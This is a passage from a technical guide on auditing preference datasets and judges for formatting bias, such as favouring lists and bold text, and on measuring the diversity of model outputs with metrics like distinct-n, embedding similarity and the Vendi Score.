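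Counts are useful alongside yes-or-no tags, because a tag alone can't distinguish an answer with one bold word from an answer with thirty. The later steps also need a single overall format for each response. One workable rule is to call a response a list if it has at least three list items, headed sections if it has headers but fewer than three list items, and plain prose otherwise.

### Comparing chosen and rejected responses

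Here is an invented dataset of 1,000 pairs, tagged by that rule:

| Format | Chosen | Rejected | Format gap | Chosen ÷ rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List | 820 | 500 | +32 points | 1.64 |
| Plain prose | 120 | 300 | −18 points | 0.40 |
| Headed sections | 60 | 200 | −14 points | 0.30 |

The last column gives the density ratio from the previous section, assuming the ratio depends only on format. Headed sections have a smaller gap than prose but a lower ratio, so training pushes against them slightly harder than against prose. At the DPO optimum, the odds of a list rather than prose rise by a factor of 1.64/0.40, or 4.1, with $\beta = 1$ and by a factor of about 1.3 million with $\beta = 0.1$, though real runs stop far short of that.

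With 1,000 pairs, the gap for lists has a sampling error of only about 4 points either way, if the formats of the two responses vary independently. With 100 pairs, the error would be about 12 points, which matters once the developer splits the data into smaller groups.

As in the previous section, the same totals can come from different pairings. Here are two that fit this dataset, where the favoured format in a pair is the one with the higher ratio:

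| How the formats pair up | Same format twice | Favoured format chosen | Favoured format rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 458 | 434 | 108 |
| With as many matches as possible | 680 | 320 | 0 |

The second dataset is more dangerous because lists win all 320 of its mixed pairs. The audit should therefore count wins and losses among mixed pairs as well as measure overall shares.

An audit can also look for patterns that nobody would think to list as formats. *UNMASK* (2026) reports such patterns as odds ratios, where 1 means no association. In a set of mathematics pairs, the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" had an odds ratio of 22.7 in favour of the chosen response. In another subset, built to be neutral in length, measures of greater length were still associated with rejection, at odds ratios of about 2. An audit that tests this many patterns needs to correct for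 multiple tests, because some patterns will appear to matter by chance. In one subset, none of 95 patterns remained significant after correction. *UNMASK* notes that this could mean that the subset has no surface signal, or that the patterns cannot capture the signal it has.

### Repeating the comparison by type of request

An overall gap doesn't show whether lists won where they belong. Suppose that the same 1,000 pairs divide as follows:

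| Type of request | Pairs | Lists among chosen | Lists among rejected | Format gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and recipes | 400 | 380 (95%) | 300 (75%) | +20 points |
| Factual questions | 300 | 240 (80%) | 120 (40%) | +40 points |
| Personal messages | 300 | 200 (67%) | 80 (27%) | +40 points |

The overall gap of 32 points is the average of these three, weighted by the number of pairs. Lists have the largest advantage where they are least useful. Training on these pairs encourages a model to use bullets for both the Suez Canal question and the condolence note.

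If lists were usually preferred for recipes and rejected for personal messages, the two gaps could cancel out to an overall gap near zero, even though the data would train the model to fit the format to the request. A small overall gap can therefore come from useful data or from data with no format signal, and the only way to tell is to break the gap down by type of request.

### Measuring the variety of formats

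Entropy puts a single number on how evenly responses spread over the formats. If $p_k$ is the share of responses in format $k$, then

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

in bits. It is zero when every response has the same format, and with three formats it can reach at most 1.58. The quantity $2^H$ is easier to read. It is the effective number of formats, meaning the number of equally common formats that would give the same entropy.

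For the chosen responses, with shares of 0.82, 0.12 and 0.06, the entropy is $0.235 + 0.367 + 0.244 \approx 0.85$ bits, or about 1.8 effective formats. For the rejected responses it is $0.500 + 0.521 + 0.464 \approx 1.49$ bits, or about 2.8. Preference training on this dataset would steer the model away from the rejected responses, which have the equivalent of nearly three equally common formats, and towards the chosen ones, which have the equivalent of fewer than two.

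A better measure than overall format entropy is how much that entropy drops once the type of request is known. Overall entropy can be low harmlessly because nearly all the requests are for recipes, or high only because the formats are random. In this example, if each response is classified only as a list or not a list, the chosen responses have an entropy of 0.68 bits overall and an average of 0.61 bits within request types, a drop of 0.07 bits. For the rejected responses, the entropy drops by 0.13 bits, from 1.00 to 0.87. Format therefore depends on the type of request nearly twice as much among the rejected responses as among the chosen ones, which a count of lists alone would not show.

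### Predicting the label from format alone

Comparing chosen and rejected responses one feature at a time can miss combinations of features, and it counts the same pattern several times when features occur together. The accuracy of a classifier trained only on format features gives a single summary figure. The developer puts the two responses in each pair in random order, subtracts the second response's feature counts from the first's, and trains a logistic regression on the differences to predict which response the judge chose. The test pairs should come from prompts not used in training. If format carries no information about the label, accuracy will be near 50%.

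In the worked example, a classifier that knows only the three formats should pick the favoured one in each mixed pair and guess when the formats match. Its overall accuracy is about 66% in both versions of the dataset. On mixed pairs alone, its accuracy is 80% if the formats pair up independently and 100% if they match as often as possible, so it is worth reporting the two figures separately.

An accuracy above 50% doesn't prove that the judge rewarded format. Stronger models may write better answers and also use more headings. A format gap can also come from who wrote the responses. In the dataset of *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), an expert wrote the chosen response in 4,899 of 5,386 pairs (91%). If experts and models format their answers differently, the chosen and rejected responses will differ in format even if every label is right. New instructions for the judge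 won't fix a gap that comes from authorship.

Published accuracy figures need care for similar reasons. Zilinskas and colleagues' formatting model predicts 63.5% of votes correctly, but its inputs also include which model wrote each answer, and the researchers measured its accuracy on the same votes they used to fit it.

Comparing items with the same format can help show whether something besides format explains the labels. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) tests such a check on planted artefacts. It uses AUC, the probability that a random positive item scores above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance level. A criterion that actually tracked a planted token predicted the labels with an AUC of 0.70, which fell to 0.50 among items with the same value of the suspect feature. Two criteria based on real quality stayed close to 0.6. The equivalent check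 for layout is to train a reward model on the pairs and test it on held-out pairs whose responses share a format. If its accuracy drops to 50% there, it has learned little except format. Passing such a check is weaker evidence than failing it, since the paper's statistical tests flagged only 6 of 68 criteria already recorded as nuisances.

In some datasets, chosen and rejected responses barely differ on a given feature. In the data of *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen responses averaged about 956 characters and rejected ones 940, and the two could not be distinguished by length. Refusals were also about equally common in both groups.

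### Testing the judge with matched pairs

The counts show what the judge chose, but a controlled test can show whether format influences its choices. The developer takes responses that have the feature, makes a copy of each with only that feature removed, and has the judge compare the two versions. The judge should see each pair in both orders, because some judges favour whichever response comes first. If the judge ignores the feature, the originals should win about 50% of the comparisons, counting each tie as half a win. With 200 pairs, chance alone can move that figure about 7 points either way.

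Removing bold leaves the sentences intact, but removing bullets can leave fragments that a judge may have good reason to dislike, so the edited text needs checking. It is safer to rewrite the list as prose with the same content. The test should also cover several types of request, because a preference for lists is less worrying in recipes than in condolence notes.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, an independent researcher, ran this kind of test on five language models from 2024 and 2025. He paired Markdown answers with plain prose that had the same content, and scored each judge by the share of pairs in which it preferred Markdown minus the share in which it preferred prose:

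| Judge | Markdown over prose | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

The longer answers in the last column added elaboration but no new facts. Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter answers but strongly favoured Markdown, so testing a judge only for length bias can miss a large formatting bias. Two people compared 30 of the Markdown and prose pairs and chose Markdown 57% of the time on average, while the four judges other than GPT-4o chose it in 73 to 97% of the same pairs. The human sample is too small to estimate people's preference for Markdown precisely, but it suggests that those four judges favour Markdown more than people do.

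The result depends on the prompt as well as the judge. When Soumik asked for step-by-step analysis before the verdict, Claude Sonnet 4's score for Markdown fell from 0.68 to 0.49. The developer should therefore test the judge with the exact prompt they will use to label the data.

To test whether the judge will prefer a worse answer because of its layout, the developer needs pairs in which the worse answer has the layout the judge may favor. Matched pairs don't test this. *BiasReducer* (2026) takes some suitable pairs from human votes. It selects those in which the voter preferred the shorter response, and the longer one was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much Markdown. A judge that relies on length and layout will do badly on these pairs.

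### What earlier datasets and judges looked like

The most detailed published audit of this kind is *From Lists to Emojis*, by Zhang, Xiong, Chen and colleagues. Its judges are now several generations old, so its figures are best read as history, but its experiments still give the clearest picture of how a bias moves from the data into a model. Zhang and colleagues began with four datasets. RLHFlow-Preference combines many public collections, LMSYS-Arena records votes by users, and GPT-4 labelled both AlpacaEval and UltraFeedback. Each cell gives the share of chosen responses with the feature, then the share of rejected ones:

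| Dataset | Pairs | Average words | Bold | Lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow-Preference | 700,000 | 167 / 140 | 2.4% / 1.7% | 15.0% / 10.8% |
| LMSYS-Arena | 49,865 | 192 / 160 | 7.6% / 4.5% | 38.8% / 31.7% |
| AlpacaEval | 169,927 | 325 / 239 | 42.8% / 16.8% | 61.7% / 50.0% |
| UltraFeedback | 61,135 | 198 / 175 | 3.2% / 2.6% | 34.5% / 27.9% |

Chosen responses were longer in all four datasets and more often had bold text and lists. Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 usually favors these features more than people do. The table is only weak evidence for this, because the datasets differ in their prompts and responses as well as in their judges.

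They also describe UltraFeedback's biases as less pronounced, perhaps because GPT-4 rated helpfulness, honesty and other qualities separately before the scores were combined. The bias is less pronounced for bold text, but not for lists. The odds of a list are 1.36 times as high among UltraFeedback's chosen responses as among its rejected ones, and 1.37 times as high in LMSYS-Arena. RLHFlow-Preference has the smallest gap for lists in percentage points but a higher odds ratio than either, at 1.46, because lists are rare in both its chosen and rejected responses.

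Next, Zhang and colleagues tested seven judges with matched pairs. They collected responses from seven language models and removed one feature at a time, giving 200 pairs per feature. These are the win rates of the version with the feature, with ties counted as half:

| Judge | Bold | List | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% |
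| Pairwise-model-Llama-3 | 97.0% | 93.5% | 70.5% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% |
| OffsetBias-RM | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% |
| Zephyr-Beta | 37.5% | 50.0% | 26.5% |

The list figures for GPT-4 Turbo and Zephyr-Beta are doubtful, because the breakdown of wins, ties and losses in *From Lists to Emojis* implies 71% and 82% instead. The other judges' bias varies widely between features. For example, ArmoRM, which scores several aspects of quality separately, was almost neutral on lists but chose bold text nearly every time.

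OffsetBias-RM is a version of FsfairX that other researchers retrained to remove several known biases, but not its preferences for bold text and lists. After retraining, the preference for bold text fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, while the preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that such shifts are a general risk because reward models rely on several correlated surface features, and correcting for one can shift their reliance to another. It therefore makes sense to repeat the whole audit, not only the part that failed, after any correction to the data or the judge.

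Compar:IA provides a much more recent measurement for human judges. Zilinskas and colleagues analysed 137,113 votes on 116 models. They estimated how much the odds of winning rise when an answer has one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival, after allowing for which model wrote each answer:

| Feature | Estimated alone | With the other four features |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% |
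| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% |

Every estimate shrinks when the five features are estimated together, because an answer with headers usually has bold text and lists too. Adding length and several measures of language lowered the estimate for bold to 11% and the one for lists to 1.7%, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. People in 2026 therefore still tend to vote for answers with bold text, but most of the apparent advantage of lists is explained by other properties of the answers that contain them. The votes are observational, so even the 11% may partly reflect that answers with bold text are better in other ways. Annotators can also prefer text because it sounds familiar (see the section on annotator guidelines).

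### How few biased pairs it takes

A small number of pairs can create a strong preference if they differ in nothing but format. To show this, Zhang and colleagues started from UltraFeedback pairs whose scores differed by more than one point, 71,600 in all, and deleted the samples that contained the feature under test. They then added a few matched pairs, always with the formatted version as the chosen response. For each mixture they trained a reward model from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and measured its preferences on separate matched pairs:

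| Biased pairs added | Preference for bold | Preference for lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

Adding list pairs that made up 0.7% of the data, about 500 pairs at most, raised the reward model's preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%. The first hundred or so pairs produced most of the change. Matched pairs differ only in format, so the whole update goes toward how the model scores format, whereas in an ordinary pair it can be spread across accuracy, tone and many other differences.

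A simple frequency count would almost certainly miss such pairs because they add only 0.7 points to the format gap, less than the gap for lists in any of the four public datasets. But in a dataset with no other lists, a count of mixed pairs would show that lists won all of them.

Zhang and colleagues tested what happens when a biased reward model labels data for DPO. They generated five responses to each of 59,000 prompts with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, used a reward model to pick the best and worst, and trained on those pairs with $\beta = 0.1$. They repeated this with four reward models: one trained on the filtered data alone, and three with added bold pairs, list pairs or both. The starting model already used bold text and lists often, and all four trained models used both more. Bold text increased most when the reward model was trained with the added bold pairs, so the reward model's bias affected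 the result. But both features also increased when the reward model was trained without any bold or list examples.

In another experiment they started from an SFT model with much lighter formatting and used the reward model with both biases. Offline DPO used 60,000 prompts in a single round. Iterative DPO used the same number in three rounds, with fresh responses from the updated model in each. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a common reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. The results were:

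| Training | Responses with bold | Responses with lists | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |

A real run can therefore make lists much more common without coming near the 98% in the previous section's calculation. Offline DPO roughly doubled the odds of a list, and iterative DPO more than tripled them. Fresh responses increased the bias towards lists here because the reward model kept labelling them with the same bias, whereas the chosen responses stayed fixed in the more forgiving calculation in the previous section. The table can't show how much of the increase came from the planted pairs, because it has no run with an unbiased reward model. The win rate rose along with the formatting, so a developer who watched only that benchmark would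 have seen steady improvement.

### Why deleting the offending pairs is not enough

If an audit finds a format bias, deleting every pair that contains the feature can correct the reward model's bias but also make the model less accurate. Zhang and colleagues tried this for bold text and lists together, which removed 57% of their pairs. The reward model's preference for bold text fell from 89% to 49%, and its preference for lists fell from 92.5% to 52.5%. But its accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of pairs with a known better answer, also fell by between 4 and 8 points in all four categories (chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning).

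*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) repeated the injection with 0.7% bold pairs and 1.4% list pairs. Filtering reduced the bias only partly and still caused a large drop on RewardBench. In the DPO experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, even the reward model whose preference data contained no lists or bold text pushed the trained model towards both. Clean preference data does not erase what a model learned earlier. Filtering also deletes many pairs in which a list was the better answer, and those pairs could teach a model when to use one.

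### What a frequency count misses

Counts also rely on the assumption that patterns common in the data become common in the output. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) reports a case where this assumption fails badly. The case concerns content rather than layout, but an audit of format counts would have the same weakness.

Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 each wrote 1,000 stories for each of five short prompts, such as "Tell me a story", with no further instructions. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of the same eleven words. More than half mentioned a lighthouse, 48% had a keeper, and 26.5% had a character called Elias.

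OLMo's developers have published its training data, so Hamilton and Mimno could search it for the source of the words. The words were rare in the pretraining data and in a collection of 2,700 recent novels. "Elias" appeared about 2.7 times per million words in the novels, 53 times per million in the stories from OLMo's post-training data (everything after pretraining), and 2,428 times per million in the generated stories. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 post-training stories, under 4%, contained any of the eleven words. An auditor looking for the dominant theme in those stories would have found fan fiction well before lighthouses.

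The share differed by training stage:

| Stage | Stories in the data | Stories with any of the 11 words | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 68,674 | 2,092 | 3.0% |
| DPO | 6,876 | 548 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 370 | 10.9% |

These stories are more concentrated in the later stages, which is consistent with preference training having selected and amplified them. But this is only a correlation. Hamilton and Mimno did not retrain OLMo without the stories or compare its output after each stage, and SFT still supplied more than two-thirds of the examples. They suggest that training may steer models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which are common in the other stories, and leave that for future work. The training data for the other three models isn't public.

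Where the data came in pairs, Hamilton and Mimno counted only the chosen responses, so the 8% doesn't show whether these words were more common in chosen responses than in rejected ones. The audit in this section would fill that gap. It would also help to have a separate count for prompts that ask for a story and nothing else, since a small share of all stories could be a large share of the responses to those prompts.

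A list of format features would also have missed lighthouses, because a script can only count patterns that someone already suspects. Interpretability tools, which look for concepts inside a model instead of strings in the text, can find some differences that nobody thought to list. The section on keeping format out of the preference signal covers these tools.

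## Measuring how varied a model's outputs are

After training, a developer can check whether the format gaps in the data changed the model's responses. This takes several measures, because wording, content and layout can change separately. Papers often report only one aspect of diversity, according to *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (2024), even though results differ between aspects and between domains.

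### Collecting the responses

A model with format collapse doesn't adapt its format to the request, so the test prompts must call for different formats. A workable set has 200 prompts that were not used in training, 40 from each of five types, such as recipes, factual questions, personal messages, explanations and stories. The prompts should not specify a layout, which is why *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* removed instructions such as "write in bullet points" from its prompts. Public collections of open-ended prompts are useful for testing variety of content, but they leave out questions with one right answer, such as when the Suez Canal opened. An unwanted heading is easiest to recognise in answers to such questions.

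Published studies usually draw between 10 and 50 responses per prompt. Twenty is a reasonable compromise. The number should be the same for every model, because several measures change with sample size.

The sampling settings must also stay fixed. At a temperature of 1.0, the software samples from the model's own probabilities, while lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens. Top-p limits the choice to the smallest set of tokens that together reach a given probability. Many studies use a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.9, but this can make formats look more uniform than they are. If a model gives the opening token of a heading a probability of 95%, a top-p of 0.9 excludes every other token, and every response opens with a heading. Measuring with top-p at 1.0 shows the effect of training without this cutoff, and a second run at the product's settings is needed to measure the variety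 users will see.

Broken text can look varied, so responses need to pass a quality check before anyone measures their diversity. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 models with people in 13 languages. Two small Gemma models seemed highly varied in Japanese and Basque only because they wrote incoherent strings. A language model judging quality should see the text without its Markdown, since most of the judges in the previous section favoured formatted answers.

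Confidence intervals should treat the prompt as the unit. Fifty responses to one prompt make 1,225 pairs, but the pairs are not independent. A developer can draw 200 prompts from the set with replacement, recompute the measure, repeat this thousands of times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Adding prompts narrows the interval more than adding responses per prompt. If the effect of tuning has a standard deviation of 0.5 across prompts, the interval is about ±0.07 with 200 prompts and about ±0.2 with 20.

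The main comparison is with the model before preference tuning, on the same prompts. A base model is harder to compare with because it may not follow requests. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) gave its base models the opening words "Once upon a time" for each story. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* gave its base models three example answers in the prompt, so it treats them only as a rough reference.

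Human text is the benchmark for how varied a model's outputs should be. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models are more varied than the text they should match. But new human answers are hard to collect. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) ran a small pilot with crowdsourced answers, then left it out because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

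### Measures of wording

An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive words or tokens. Distinct-n pools all the responses to a prompt and divides the number of different n-grams by the total number. If $G_n$ is the full list of n-grams and $U_n$ is the list without repeats, then

$$\text{Distinct-}n = \frac{|U_n|}{|G_n|}$$

A score of 1 means that no n-gram occurs twice. Longer responses score lower because common words recur, so a model can seem to lose variety simply by writing more. Adding responses has the same effect. The expectation-adjusted version, or EAD, is meant to correct for this. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) defines it as

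$$\text{EAD-}n = \frac{|U_n|}{M\left(1 - \left(\frac{M-1}{M}\right)^{|G_n|}\right)}, \qquad M = (\text{vocabulary size})^n$$

The denominator is the expected number of different n-grams if each were drawn at random from all $M$ possibilities. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and ten responses of 300 tokens each, it is about 2,912 for single tokens, compared with 3,000 in the uncorrected version. For pairs of tokens, $M$ is 2.5 billion and the correction has almost no effect. At ordinary lengths, this formula leaves most of the length bias, so cutting all the responses to the same length is safer.

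Davey and colleagues compare responses in pairs instead of pooling them. For each pair, they divide the number of four-character sequences that appear in both responses by the number that appear in either, then average over the pairs. This allows a fair comparison between 50 responses from a model and the three or so human answers to the same prompt.

The compression ratio is the size of the combined responses divided by their size after compression with a program such as gzip. Repeated text compresses well, so a higher ratio means less variety. The ratio picks up long repeated phrases that distinct-n with a small $n$ can miss, but it also depends on length. Gzip only finds repeats within the previous 32 kilobytes, which is about 14 responses at the average length in the study by Davey and colleagues. Repeated headings and bullets also raise the ratio, so it is useful to compute it with and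 without the Markdown.

All of these measures can give high scores to responses that are alike in every way that matters to a reader. Here are two invented answers to a request for a condolence note:

| Part | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bold heading | A Message of Sympathy | With Deepest Condolences |
| First bullet | Sorry about your father. | My heart aches over Dad's passing. |
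| Second bullet | He told wonderful stories. | What great tales we heard from him! |
| Third bullet | Call me if you need anything. | Please phone whenever help would be useful. |

The two notes contain 41 words, all different, so distinct-1 is 1, its maximum. Yet both have a heading and three bullets and make the same three points in the same order, so someone who disliked the first note would get little from the second.

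Real models also show this pattern. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, answers from 18 models to the same prompts were similar in overall meaning but much less similar in wording.

### Measures of meaning

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two lists and is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. If $z_i$ is the embedding of the $i$-th of $n$ responses, the mean embedding distance is

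$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(z_i, z_j)$$

This can detect that the two condolence notes have similar content, which a word count cannot. But *Seeing the Hivemind* (2026) warns that such measures can't separate new wording from new ideas. A change in $D$ could therefore come from either.

Embeddings also largely miss layout. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, eight people rated the similarity of 90 pairs of responses, with three ratings per pair. Embedding similarity had a rank correlation of 0.42 with their ratings of meaning but only 0.14 with their ratings of form, which was not statistically significant. Checking whether the two responses matched in using or not using lists gave a correlation of 0.59 with the ratings of form. Form also contributed separately to the raters' judgements of overall similarity, though less than meaning did.

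The same paper describes a better measure of shared content. The measure matches each sentence with the most similar sentence in the other response and averages the similarities. With the same embedding model, this raised the correlation with human ratings of meaning from 0.42 to 0.61. Comparing whole responses can miss differences in detail. For example, two answers about linear graphs had an embedding similarity of 0.85, although they gave incompatible definitions. The raters gave that pair 3 out of 5 for meaning and 1 out of 5 for form.

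Contradiction-based diversity uses a natural language inference model, which classifies whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. A simple version adds a point for each pair of responses that contradict each other and subtracts one for each pair in which one implies the other. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) describes such measures as testing the variety of propositions or opinions. They suit questions such as which car to buy, where different answers conflict. They are less useful for stories, which can follow the same formula and still contradict each other on names and events. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, two fully trained models wrote stories that were much closer together in embedding space than the base model's, but the stories still counted as logically distinct on this measure.

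### The Vendi Score

It is hard to tell from a mean distance how many different kinds of response a set contains. If there are two equally common and completely unrelated kinds, two random draws differ 50% of the time. With four such kinds they differ 75% of the time, and with eight, 87.5%. Each doubling of the number of kinds raises the mean distance by less than the last. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) proposed a measure that doubles when the number of such kinds doubles.

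It begins with a table $K$ of the similarities between all pairs of $n$ responses, where each response has a similarity of 1 with itself. The eigenvalues of $K/n$, written $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$, measure how much of the sample lies along each independent direction. They add up to 1, so they can be treated like shares. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

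Suppose that three of four responses are identical and the fourth is unrelated to them:

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 & 0\\ 1 & 1 & 1 & 0\\ 1 & 1 & 1 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \lambda = (0.75,\ 0.25,\ 0,\ 0)$$

The three copies share one direction, which holds three-quarters of the sample, and the other response holds the rest. The score is therefore

$$\exp\big(-0.75\log 0.75 - 0.25\log 0.25\big) = e^{0.562} \approx 1.75$$

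The set is as varied as 1.75 completely different responses. Four identical responses would score 1, and four unrelated ones would score 4.

*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) adds versions of the score that give more weight to rare items or to duplicates. In this example, a version that gives more weight to rare items (order 0.5) yields 1.87 and is better for detecting whether unusual answers remain after tuning. The version most sensitive to duplicates (infinite order) yields 1.33 and is better for detecting whether one answer dominates.

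The score's meaning depends largely on the similarity function, which the developer chooses. If two responses have a similarity of 1 when their format tags match and 0 when they don't, the score equals the effective number of formats from the previous section. With embeddings, the score is usually too low to be read as a count of ideas, because answers to the same prompt are never completely unrelated. If the fourth response in the example had a similarity of 0.7 with the others, the score would fall from 1.75 to 1.41. Four different ideas, all with similarities of 0.7, would score about 2.2 instead of 4.

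### "Artificial Hivemind" and the problem of a baseline

An embedding similarity of 0.7 is realistic for different ideas on one topic, so embedding results are easy to misread. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used embedding similarity to study repetition in more than 70 models. They collected 26,070 open-ended queries from real conversations with ChatGPT and tested the models on 100 of them. Each model answered each of those queries 50 times, at a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.9.

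In the main results for 25 models, a model's answers to the same query had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Some outputs matched word for word. When asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth, two Qwen models both replied "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." A two-dimensional plot of the 25 models' metaphors about time showed a large group about a river and a smaller one about a weaver.

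As a baseline, Jiang and colleagues report a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 for random pairs of answers to different queries. But two answers to the same query share a topic, a language and usually a tone, so they would score higher even if their ideas had nothing in common. Schaeffer and colleagues measured this effect on responses from 43 of the original models. They grouped the answers to each query by idea, once using the embeddings and once using a language model that read the text. Pairs of answers to the same query that expressed different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' same-query pairs exceeded 0.8 about two to three times as often. Some repetition remains after correcting for the shared query, but much less than the comparison with random pairs suggests.

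Schaeffer and colleagues also labelled what each metaphor compared time to. In the original data, 90% of the answers used a river and only 3% used weaving. The content was therefore even more concentrated than the two groups visible in the plot suggested.

Davey and colleagues supply some of the missing human comparison. They took 390 prompts with about three human answers each from Open Assistant 2 and sampled each model 50 times per prompt:

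| Two answers to the same prompt | Mean embedding similarity |
|---|---|
| From one model, sampled twice | 0.857 |
| From two different models | 0.750 |
| From two different people | 0.657 |

The fairest comparison is between different models and different people, a gap of 0.093. The gap of 0.200 between the first row and the last compares repeated samples from one model with answers from several people, because a person can't be resampled. That larger gap remained with two other embedding models and with shared four-character sequences. The models' answers were about four times as long as the people's, but cutting every answer to 500 characters barely changed the larger gap. Davey and colleagues did not use the other measures to compare different models, so the evidence for the smaller gap is weaker.

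### Counting answers that differ in use

Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark *NoveltyBench*, which treats two answers as functionally equivalent if a user who has seen one would gain little from the other. It has 100 prompts of their own and 1,000 from real conversations, asking for example for a riddle, a capital city in Africa or the roll of an imaginary die. They labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by hand and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them to judge equivalence.

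The classifier then sorts $k$ responses into groups. It compares each new response with a random member of each existing group and starts a new group if none matches. The measure $\text{distinct}_k$ is the number of groups. The measure's accuracy depends on the classifier, which was tested on only 100 pairs. The main text reports the classifier's accuracy as 79% and the appendix reports it as 71%, so small differences in $\text{distinct}_k$ between models mean little.

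A second measure combines variety with quality:

$$\text{utility}_k = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} b_i\,u_i\,p^{\,i-1}}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} p^{\,i-1}}$$

Here $u_i$ is the quality of the $i$-th response on a scale from 1 to 10, $b_i$ is 1 if the response starts a new group and 0 otherwise, and $p$ is the chance that the user asks for another answer after each one. Zhang and colleagues set $p$ to 0.8 and $k$ to 10. A model would score 2.24 if it gave the same perfect answer ten times and 10 if it gave ten different perfect answers.

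These are some of their results for models that are now several generations old:

| Model | Different answers out of 10 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |

Llama 3.2 1B gave more distinct answers than any other model but scored below GPT-4o on utility, which means much of its variety had little value. For a human baseline, eight of the researchers answered the 100 prompts they had written. Most of the leading models were less varied than this small group from one institution. Three models roughly matched the group when Zhang and colleagues kept the earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one. The models could therefore produce other answers but rarely did so in independent samples.

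NoveltyBench deliberately ignores differences in style, tone and length, so it is a good test of variety in content but can't detect format collapse. A model could give ten different soup recipes, all in the same list format, and still get the highest score for variety. The benchmark also doesn't establish whether users want variety. Someone who asks a model to roll a die wants the results to vary, but someone who asks for the best car may prefer a consistent recommendation.

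### Patterns that surface measures miss

Some patterns in a model's outputs can be detected only by labelling the outputs for them. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 workshop paper, found that stories became less varied in their type of opening and their emotional arc (how the mood changes from beginning to end), even when the training method was designed to preserve diversity. Researchers usually judge such methods by the variety of words or embeddings, which can improve even if every story still moves from grief to hope. The paper's preliminary explanation is that training exploits and amplifies preferences hidden in the data. Similarly, according to *Narrative Flattening* (2026), Russell and colleagues found that AI stories favour tidy, single-thread plots and cover a narrower range of narrative structures than human ones.

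A rise in an embedding measure can also be misleading. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors on 12 topics, then added the role of a poet who avoids clichés to the prompt. A measure closely related to the Vendi Score rose by 66% within models. But when a language model sorted the answers by idea, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant.

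To separate such effects, *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* uses 25 measures in five groups: meaning, vocabulary, grammar, structure, and style and presentation. Several of its results for layout are simple percentages. They show how often two answers to the same prompt disagree about whether to use a feature:

| Feature | Same model | Different models |
|---|---|---|
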